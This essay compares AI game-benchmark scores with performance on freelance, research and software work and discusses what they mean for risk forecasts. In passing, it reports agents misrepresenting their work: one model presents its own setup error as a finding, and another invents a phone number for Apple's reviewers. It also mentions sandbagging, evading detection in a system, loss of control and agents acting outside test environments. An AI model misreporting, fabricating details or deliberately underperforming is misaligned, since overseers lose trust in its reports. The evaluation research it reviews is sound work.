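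ARC-AGI-3 hides the goals of its games, but a player who completes the first level has an example of winning. A freelancer who finishes one logo for a client may still not know what the client will want from the next, because the client may not know either. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can discover a crisp win condition, but not whether it can make a reasonable decision when there isn't one.

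According to Faisal, the organisers see the same abilities, including planning and acquiring goals, in AI's recent proofs of famous mathematical conjectures. That is some evidence that skill at the games goes along with skill at something far more valuable. But a program can also check a formal proof, so the example doesn't show whether the same is true of work that people have to judge.

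## The same models on paid and professional work

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 produced acceptable work on 41.3% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each reached about 21%, although Astra had won nearly every ARC-AGI-3 game two months earlier. Game scores might still identify the best model for paid work or show how fast agents are improving, but testing that requires examining how people grade the work.

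### Freelance projects with a professional's answer

Most of the 240 projects are past jobs that the researchers bought from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace. They cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the brief and the files the professional started from, and has to hand in finished work.

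Three people then judge the result against the professional's work and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues report that a judgement took 11.4 minutes on average.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of the projects (2.5%). Those six were worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991 (1.2%), so they paid less than average.

The judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly all the work is bad. Two people who each accepted a random 3% of the deliverables would also agree about 94% of the time. The figure doesn't show how well judges agree about work that is almost good enough, which agents now produce much more often. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the work became more complex, and suggested using more experienced judges and giving them more time.

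The projects also avoid some difficulties common in freelance work. Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that involve dealing with a client or working in a team, and they checked that each brief and its files contained enough information to finish the job. An agent that passed every project might still struggle with a client who repeatedly changes the requirements.

The November scores come from a table that Anthropic published to promote Fable 5.2. They correspond to 99 of the 240 projects for Fable 5.2, 51 for Opus 5.5 and 50 for Astra. A one-project difference is no reason to prefer Opus 5.5 to Astra. If the projects were a random sample of similar work, the 95% interval for Astra would run from about 16% to 26%. Fable 5.2's lead of 48 projects over Opus 5.5 is much too large to be due to chance.

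### Better agents with better equipment

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best rate on the index rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in under eight months. Claude Fable 5 set the new record, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The previous leader, Claude Opus 4.6, had reached 4.2%.

The three newer models also had a better setup. They ran in their developers' own coding harnesses, on a virtual desktop with more than 30 professional programs for jobs such as 3D modelling and video editing. Each had up to 24 hours for a project and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token. A second agent acted as a demanding client. It opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back until it approved the result or the budget ran out.

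The Center added this critic because agents tended to be too optimistic about their own work, and found that results improved. The critic supplies some of the feedback that games provide automatically, so the improvement is some evidence that agents do well at games partly because they get that feedback. But the Center doesn't report how large the improvement was, or how Opus 4.6 would have done with the same setup, so it's unclear how much of the rise to 15.8% came from the models.

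### Epoch AI's attempt to automate itself

Epoch AI tested models on tasks that its own staff do regularly, so it could judge the results by a standard it already used. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, in which six models tried 11 tasks. These included designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools and planning research projects. Each model had about as much context as a new employee, and its own workspace and Google account. It got one attempt at each task and no help.

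Epoch graded the results against lists of what it would require from an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65%.

Hong and colleagues warn that meeting 65% of the requirements doesn't put the models 65% of the way to doing the job, because they may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every result if a person had submitted it.

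One of Astra's mistakes shows why. In a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The experiment had run and produced numbers, so Astra got no signal from it that the set-up was wrong.

The average also excludes a basic chart-making task, which Epoch dropped because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once models can do them, the average will understate how much of Epoch's work models can do and how fast they are improving.

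In November, Hong tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though both are at the top of Epoch's general capabilities index.

The models tended to accept their first attempts, reuse existing ideas and miss the most important findings in their own results. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. A game player can tell that a first attempt has failed because the level doesn't end, but a researcher working without colleagues, as the models were, may not find out that a first draft is inadequate.

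The same two models ranked in the opposite order on another set of professional tasks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance, though they thought it was bad at software engineering. No game's ranking of the two models could match both results, so a forecaster has to decide which work matters before asking whether a game predicts it.

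### How the grader changes the score

Human judges are slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI agent to do the judging. The agent opened and inspected both the AI's work and the professional's, then decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The Center adjusted the agent's threshold until the agent accepted about as much work by four earlier models as people had, then tested it on two models that hadn't been used to set the threshold.

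| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models combined | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between its verdicts and people's. But it gave both new models success rates more than twice as high as people did.

For example, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and provide realistic pictures of the result. It made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and untextured. To catch this, a judge has to open the model in the right program and look at it, and agents themselves are bad at this kind of task.

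Newer AI judges won't necessarily be fairer. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 published findings about language models on 20 newer models. Twenty-two of the effects had largely disappeared, but AI judges' preference for their own output had grown stronger.

How models compare also depends on how their work is scored. Anthropic's table gives results for AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, both as the percentage of a marking scheme that a model satisfied and as an Elo rating, which summarises head-to-head comparisons. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 are almost level on the marking scheme, at 61.5% and 61.2%. But Opus 5.5 is 131 points ahead on Elo, which on the usual scale means it would win about 68% of comparisons with Fable 5.1. It is also slightly ahead of Fable 5.2 on Elo, although it satisfied five percentage points less of the marking scheme.

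Code is often judged either by automatic tests or by a human reviewer. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, compared the two in 2025 and found that code which passed the tests often wasn't fit to use without changes. Tests check whether a change works, but the people who maintain a project also care whether they can understand it later. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues write in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that maintainers don't accept most of the solutions that pass the tests in SWE-bench.

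FrontierCode 2.0, a newer benchmark from the coding company Cognition, therefore grades a code change on whether a maintainer would merge it into the project. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, Opus 5.5 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Fable 5.1 32.4%. They rank in the same order on the Remote Labor Index. A random ordering of four models would match one time in 24, but the two middle models are too close on the index for their order to be meaningful.

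Scores also depend on how consistently a model has to succeed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly altered questions. An employer who wants an agent to process invoices every day needs that consistency, which ARC Prize's single runs can't measure.

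### An agent publishes an iPhone app

All these tests still use a fixed set of tasks in controlled conditions. Kapoor and colleagues propose adding open-world evaluations, in which an agent attempts one or a few long tasks, usually in the real world. People can help the agent past obstacles the test isn't meant to measure, and researchers then study the record of what it did.

Part of their argument applies directly to games. If a task is precise enough for a program to mark, developers can also train a model on it, so agents may become much better at such tasks than at others. But they think benchmarks can also make agents look worse than they are. A CAPTCHA, for example, may stop an agent that could have done the rest of the task.

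Kapoor and colleagues belong to CRUX, a group of 17 researchers who plan to run open-world evaluations regularly. For their first evaluation, they asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They were less interested in the programming than in the other work the agent had to do, such as publishing a privacy policy, filling in Apple's forms and satisfying reviewers whom the researchers didn't control.

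The agent built and submitted a breathing exercise app in 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The agent needed avoidable help once, when it couldn't find login details the researchers had already given it. It also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers instead of asking for the real one. The app works, except for a sound switch that does nothing.

Opus 4.6 could handle a long practical job despite scoring 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. The most likely explanation is that a model learns a great deal about building apps from its training data, while the designers of ARC-AGI-3 tried to make such knowledge useless. A low score on an unfamiliar game is therefore weak evidence that an agent can't do a familiar job.

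The experiment cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost only $25, and the agent spent nearly all the rest checking every five minutes whether Apple had replied. The researchers also spent about eight hours preparing and held two rehearsals. Some similar projects cost far more. For example, an engineer at Anthropic spent about $20,000 having Claude write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run.

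One run can't show how often an agent would succeed, and nobody can repeat it exactly, because websites and Apple's reviewers change. The verdict can depend on what the observer cares about. The compiler impressed people who wanted to know whether an agent could work productively for a long time. But it initially failed to compile one of the simplest programs, which mattered more to people who wanted to use it. Human help also makes it harder to say what the agent did alone. Kapoor and colleagues accept that such tests aren't useful for comparing models.

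But one published app is enough to refute the claim that no agent can get an app through Apple's review. The researchers warned Apple a month before they announced the result.

### Game scores and work scores side by side

The table below orders models by their scores on the Remote Labor Index. GPT-6.2 Astra has no score on that index, so it comes last. Dashes mark missing scores.

| Model | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | ARC-AGI-3, provider's harness | Vending-Bench 2 | Remote Labor Index | FrontierCode 2.0 | Epoch's own tasks |
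|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | — | — | 4.2% | — | — |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | — | — | 6.3% | — | — |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | — | — | 8.3% | — | — |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | — | — | — | 17.9% | 32.4% | 65% (October) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | $15,500 | 20.8% | 42.8% | 65% (October) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | — | — | $9,200 | 21.3% | 45.5% | — |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | $9,600 | 41.3% | 49.1% | 82% (November) |
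| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | — | — | — | 65% (November) |

Harnesses differ between the columns and within the Remote Labor Index column. Opus 4.6 ran in Anthropic's Claude Cowork, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 ran with the coding harnesses and the critic. Anthropic's table doesn't name the harness used for the four later scores.

Astra's row confirms that game scores are a very poor guide to the level of work scores.

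One reason is that a game score depends heavily on the difficulty setting. Epoch also tests models on Slay the Spire, a strategy game in which the player builds a deck of cards. Mantell and Stewart report that Astra won 98% of its runs at the basic difficulty and 17% at the hardest, where the best human players win an estimated 85%. Neither percentage is a better measure of Astra's "planning ability" than the other. To predict an agent's success rate at work from its game score, researchers have to measure other agents on both and assume that the relationship holds for the new one.

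Five models have scores on both the index and ARC-AGI-3's standard harness, and the rank correlation between the two is 0.9. But the five models were released in exactly the order of their index scores, so release dates alone would have ranked them perfectly, and the ARC-AGI-3 scores add nothing to that ranking.

Comparing models released close together is a fairer test, but the result depends on the harness. In the standard harness, Fable 5.2 beats both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. This matches its lead over GPT-6 Astra on freelance projects and over GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch's tasks. In the providers' harnesses, both OpenAI models score slightly higher than Fable 5.2. Astra also does much better than Fable 5.2 at running the vending business.

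The standard harness may do better because a worker on a long project must also decide which thoughts to write down. But both comparisons involve Fable 5.2, so one unusually good worker could explain the whole pattern. One of the two work rankings also reverses on Kan and colleagues' tasks.

Both kinds of score rose steeply in 2026, but at different times. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, success on freelance projects doubled while the game score stayed below 2%. After Astra reached 99.9% on the game in September, the best success rate on the freelance index roughly doubled again, but the game score in the providers' harnesses was already too close to 100% to rise with it.

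ARC-AGI-3 could therefore track progress only briefly, mostly between July and September. The standard harness has lasted longer, since its best score is still 81.2%. To follow a trend for several years, a forecaster needs a game with many levels of difficulty, or a series of games that overlap enough to link their scores.

### Why good players do unacceptable work

The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rates on freelance projects stayed level or rose slightly as the time a professional had needed increased. Models couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished some that would take a person hours, such as certain kinds of digital art. If agents struggled with freelance projects mainly because these require more planning over many steps than games do, they should have failed more often on the longer ones.

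This is good evidence against a simple version of the planning explanation, though the hours a person needs aren't the same as the steps an agent takes. Planning could also fail in ways that have little to do with length. In the original study, 35.7% of deliverables were incomplete. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client asked for eight minutes. The agent may have planned badly, or its video tool may have made only short clips and the agent never checked the result.

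Weak handling of images and files contributed to the agents' failures. Mazeika and colleagues found corrupted or unusable files in 17.6% of deliverables and inconsistencies, such as a house that looked different from each angle, in 14.8%. The early successes were mostly in audio, image generation, writing and code for charts, where agents either had good tools or could work in text. Errors in visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with those questions than with questions in text.

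But a model needs more than good vision to do well on freelance projects. In Anthropic's table, Astra scored 71.0% on a chart-reading test and Fable 5.2 scored 73.4%, yet Fable 5.2 completed twice as many freelance projects. Scores on a simulated robotics test match the index better, with 64.9% for Fable 5.2 and between 27.6% and 39.4% for the other three models. Skill with three-dimensional objects might therefore matter, since the index includes a lot of 3D design. With only four models and more than a dozen tests to choose from, though, one was likely to match by chance.

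Missing context can't explain much of the gap on the index, because the researchers kept only projects with sufficient briefs and files. It could matter more at Epoch, where experienced employees know things that new ones don't. But Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its graphic style, and the model still produced a chart with far too much on it, while an Epoch designer made a simple one. Fable seems to have had the relevant information but failed to apply it.

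Strict grading explains part of the gap, because a judge who accepted rough drafts would have passed more of the work. But even the lenient automated judge accepted less than a fifth of the work by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

Agents can also fall short when no person judges their work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to invent a method for training models as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the agents had never seen. The score was the measured improvement in performance, and the best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This is only one research problem, but it suggests that a task with a goal a program can measure can still be hard when the agent has to come up with the approach.

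The explanation that fits the most evidence is that agents are bad at judging their own work. Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures to agents' inability to check and correct their work, especially when checking meant looking at a building or playing through a game. Poor self-assessment would also explain why an outside critic helped, why Epoch's models settled for their first attempts, and why Astra mistook its own error for a discovery. ARC-AGI-3 requires much less of this ability because the game determines when a level is complete.

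Researchers could test this explanation by telling agents, after each attempt at a freelance project, whether human judges would accept it, and measuring how much the success rate rises. They could also remove a game's signal that a level is over and make the player decide when to submit. If the explanation is right, the gap between games and projects should shrink in both experiments.

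## What a planning score is worth in a forecast of risk

A planning score should be a better guide to some risks than to others, because some of the dangerous things an AI agent might do are much more like games. An agent that tries to break into a computer system can tell when it has succeeded, but one that chooses a research direction may not learn for months whether it chose well. A planning score can also overstate or understate how capable an agent is.

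### Dangerous tasks with and without a clear goal

Forecasts of AI risk depend heavily on three kinds of long task: AI research done mostly by AI, cyber operations, and sustained action outside human control. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, published probabilities for two of these on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She gave a 10% chance that by the end of the year the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and have its rate of progress fall by less than a quarter. She gave a 0.5% chance of an unrecoverable loss of control, in which nobody controls a population of AI systems and even the US military can't stop them.

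The table gives rough judgements of how far five such tasks supply the six kinds of help that games usually give.

| Task | Stated goal | List of legal moves | Visible state | Feedback that ends the task | Cheap retries | No competing duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making a training program run faster | Yes | No | Mostly | Partly: a measured speed, but no sign that it is the best possible | Yes, apart from computing costs | Mostly |
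| Choosing a research direction | No | No | No | No | Few | No |
| Gaining access to a computer system | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Many in practice, fewer against an alert defender | Partly |
| Staying unnoticed in that system | Partly | No | No | No | Few | No |
| Operating for months without human support | Partly | No | Partly | No | Few | No |

AI research includes both well-defined tasks and tasks that require judgment about what to pursue. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher up to a few days. People still set the research priorities and decided which ideas and results to pursue.

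A clear goal also makes a low success rate more dangerous. If an agent gets into a system on 5% of attempts and can tell when it has succeeded, 60 independent attempts give it a 95% chance of getting in at least once. A research programme can't rely on repeated attempts in the same way, because much of the work is recognising which one of 20 ideas is good.

### Measuring a task by the time people need

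METR's time horizon tries to express what agents can do in a unit that means something outside the test. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the time people needed. One way to write the curve is

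p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p is the agent's probability of success, t is the human working time and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the value of t at which p is one half.

Suppose h is 12 hours and k is 1, a value invented for this example. The agent then has an 80% chance of completing a task that takes people three hours, but its chance reaches 99% only on tasks that take them about seven minutes. An agent with a long 50% horizon can therefore still fail often on short tasks.

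The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This weakens the calculation about 60 attempts, because repeating a task that an agent always fails doesn't help.

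Time-horizon estimates rose quickly in 2026. When Cotra made her forecasts in January, the longest was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 in February and, after correcting a calculation error on 3 March, estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wide because METR had too few tasks that the model couldn't do. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable.

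METR then added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. Kwa and colleagues had found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks, including failed attempts that METR had left out. This never changed the doubling time by more than 10%. But an error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people's times would make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

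Doubling the time a task takes people also doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

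### Clean tasks and messy ones

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified so that a program can score them. It calls them much "cleaner" than most paid work. The tasks are more like real jobs than those in ARC-AGI-3, but most of them also have crisp win conditions.

To examine what this leaves out, Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as surroundings that change during the task or mistakes that can't be undone. Agents did worse on messier tasks than task length would predict, but they improved about as fast on messier tasks as on cleaner ones. If that holds for still messier work, the time horizon overstates how much agents can do now but gives a fair idea of how quickly they are improving.

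Even the messier tasks in that study had answers a program could mark. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. It added tasks that depend on judgement, as described in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The first result bears directly on whether AI could run a research programme, because designing an evaluation requires deciding what is worth measuring.

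Records of agents at work inside AI companies provide another check. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of the research tasks OpenAI's staff gave them that would have taken a person two to four hours. Astra has about the same success rate on METR tasks that would take a person a working week, which is more than ten times as long.

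Part of that gap comes from how the times are measured. METR's testers don't know the project behind each task, so a job that takes one of them a week might take an employee two days. OpenAI's researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, and they may keep the simplest or the hardest for themselves.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a larger gap at a success rate of 80%. The horizons Naam extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed internally and 41 times as long as Google's. He argues that automatically marked tests favour clear-cut tasks, even within computing.

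The ratio at 80% may exaggerate the problem, though. If a fifth of the tasks that employees hand over are impossible, because a file is missing or the idea can't work, then no agent can exceed 80% success at any task length. The observed horizon at 80% would be close to zero even for an excellent agent, while the horizon at 50% would shrink much less. Naam discusses this objection. His figures also depend on converting a general capability score into a time horizon. The comparison at 50% is safer and still shows a large gap.

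### Low game scores alongside long software tasks

In the spring of 2026, a forecaster could just as easily have underestimated a model because of a low planning score. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 after the benchmark was released in March. METR had already estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours. METR's test suite then contained 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Cotra reported on 5 March that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

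Cotra also described agents that had written a web browser, written a compiler and moved a large game to a new platform, jobs that would each take a person weeks or months. The results had flaws, but she thought agents already had a time horizon of more than a hundred hours on extremely well-specified jobs like these.

Other models from that spring show the same pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, yet in May it finished Pokémon Red, a game that takes a child many hours. It needed about 112,000 steps over several months. Its low score on one set of games didn't rule out success even at a different game.

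A forecaster who took the ARC-AGI-3 scores as a measure of planning in general would have concluded that these models couldn't manage a long project. Breaking into a computer system is more like the software tasks than the games, because the goal is clear and much of the necessary knowledge is published. The low scores were therefore weak evidence that the risk of such break-ins was small.

METR's tasks also have checkable goals, so most of this evidence shows only that game scores understated agents' ability to do long software tasks. The agent that got an app through Apple's review is better evidence that the scores also understated ability at open-ended work, but it is only one run.

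### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how far a score should change a forecast. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a new system could carry out a dangerous project without help. The forecaster would then expect 200 out of 1,000 systems like it to be capable.

Suppose first that the system gets a high score on a familiar game, as 95% of capable systems and 50% of incapable ones would. Among 200 capable and 800 incapable systems, 190 capable ones and 400 incapable ones would get a high score. The probability that this system is capable is now 190/590, or about 32%.

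Suppose instead that the system gets a low score on a much stranger game, as would half of capable systems (100 of 200) and 80% of incapable ones (640 of 800). The probability that the system is capable falls only from 20% to 100/740, or about 14%, because so many capable systems also score low.

The table adds the other possible result for each game, and a third game that nearly every system now wins.

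| Game | Capable systems with a high score | Incapable systems with a high score | Probability after a high score | Probability after a low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 95% | 50% | 32% | 2% |
| Strange | 50% | 20% | 38% | 14% |
| Saturated | 99% | 97% | 20% | 8% |

A high score on the saturated game leaves the forecast at about 20%, where it started. A low score would still be informative, but only 26 systems in 1,000 would get one. A game that every system fails doesn't improve the forecast either. ARC-AGI-3 was close to that in March, but by November the leading models had nearly saturated it when run with their developers' own harnesses.

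A familiar game can become saturated even if the game stays the same. If developers train their models on it, the share of incapable systems that do well might rise from 50% to 97%. A forecaster who kept using the 50% figure would still raise the probability to 32% after every win.

Adding more games helps less than it seems to, because models that do well at one game tend to do well at similar ones for the same reasons. If the results of ten familiar games were independent once we knew whether a system was capable, ten high scores would raise the probability that it is capable from 20% to over 99%. If the other nine games always gave the same result as the first, the probability would stay at 32%, where the first high score put it.

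The value of a score also depends on whether it would change the forecaster's decision. Suppose that failing to take a precaution against a capable system would cost 20 times as much as the precaution. The precaution is worthwhile whenever the probability that the system is capable is above 5%. Both 32% and 14% are above that, so neither result in the first two examples would change the decision. A low score on the familiar game would change it, because the probability would fall to 2%.

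For grave risks, the most useful test may therefore be one that capable systems almost never fail. Showing that a test has this property would be hard, and a model could defeat the test by deliberately doing badly. Nobody knows the percentages in the second and third columns for any real game. Estimating them would take many systems whose ability to do the dangerous project is already known, and the same-model comparisons so far involve only a handful of systems.

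### How a forecaster used games in 2026

In her January forecasts, Cotra gave about an 80% chance that by the end of the year AI would play Pokémon, or something similarly difficult, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old, and about a 20% chance that it would achieve a win rate in Slay the Spire 2 comparable to a top player's. The sequel was new, so models would have had less chance to memorise advice about it than about the original. For both forecasts, she ruled out special training on the game and allowed only a generic harness.

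In August she reviewed these forecasts in "Hurtling through 2026", also on Planned Obsolescence (2026). The Pokémon forecast had come true, but the Slay the Spire 2 forecast had not. Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in June in about 50 hours, after Opus 4.7's slow run. In Slay the Spire 2, agents in one project, using a harness built for the game, had won six of ten runs at the basic difficulty and none of 21 at a level two steps higher.

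Cotra is interested in games mainly because they show whether an agent can try things out and improve over several hours. This use is narrower and easier to defend than treating a win as a sign of general planning ability. An agent working for months in unfamiliar surroundings would need to learn as it went. A result from a harness full of advice about the game would be weak evidence that it can, so her conditions matter as much as the win rate.

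She had also given an 80% chance that an agent could organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, and by August it wasn't clear whether one could. She had given a 20% chance to a wedding for 100 guests, which agents were nowhere near being able to organise. She judged that progress was well ahead of her expectations in mathematics, somewhat ahead in games, and roughly on track in logistics.

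These are one person's judgements about a few tasks, but they fit the idea that AI reaches clear goals sooner. Cotra acknowledges that she chose the milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI. AI was reaching them 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted, but she didn't think this should automatically raise her probabilities for automated AI research or loss of control.

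### Forecasting benchmarks and forecasting their effects

A larger group of forecasters faced a similar problem in the 2025 AI Digest survey. The survey asked 421 people, most of them fairly junior and worried about AI, to predict the state of AI at the end of that year. Epoch AI helped analyse the results.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; the human baseline is 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
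| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were mostly good, with the largest miss on the hacking competitions. The forecasters did much worse on revenue and public concern, overestimating one and underestimating the other, so they couldn't have used the benchmark scores to decide which way to adjust those forecasts.

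Forecasters in the survey also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk level in several areas. Their median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three levels rose. Averaging the squared gaps between the probabilities and the outcomes, a common way to score forecasts, gives 0.26. Lower scores are better, so this is slightly worse than answering 50% every time, which would score 0.25. Three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters' skill, and the outcomes depended on how one company applied its own rules.

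People who expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Someone can predict next year's scores well and still be badly wrong about what will follow from them, because benchmark tasks can differ from real work. RE-Bench tasks, for example, have quick feedback and rarely require doing several things at once, whereas AI researchers work with millions of lines of code and many projects in parallel.

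Forecasters can sometimes examine the risk directly instead of relying on a planning score. In October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to the research probably caused most of the acceleration.

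That is much more direct evidence about automated AI research than any game score, but outsiders can't check most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. A game score is far easier to publish and repeat, which is an advantage even when it measures the wrong thing. METR has also begun to investigate incidents in which agents acted outside their test environments, and these incidents are direct evidence of a kind that no game score provides.
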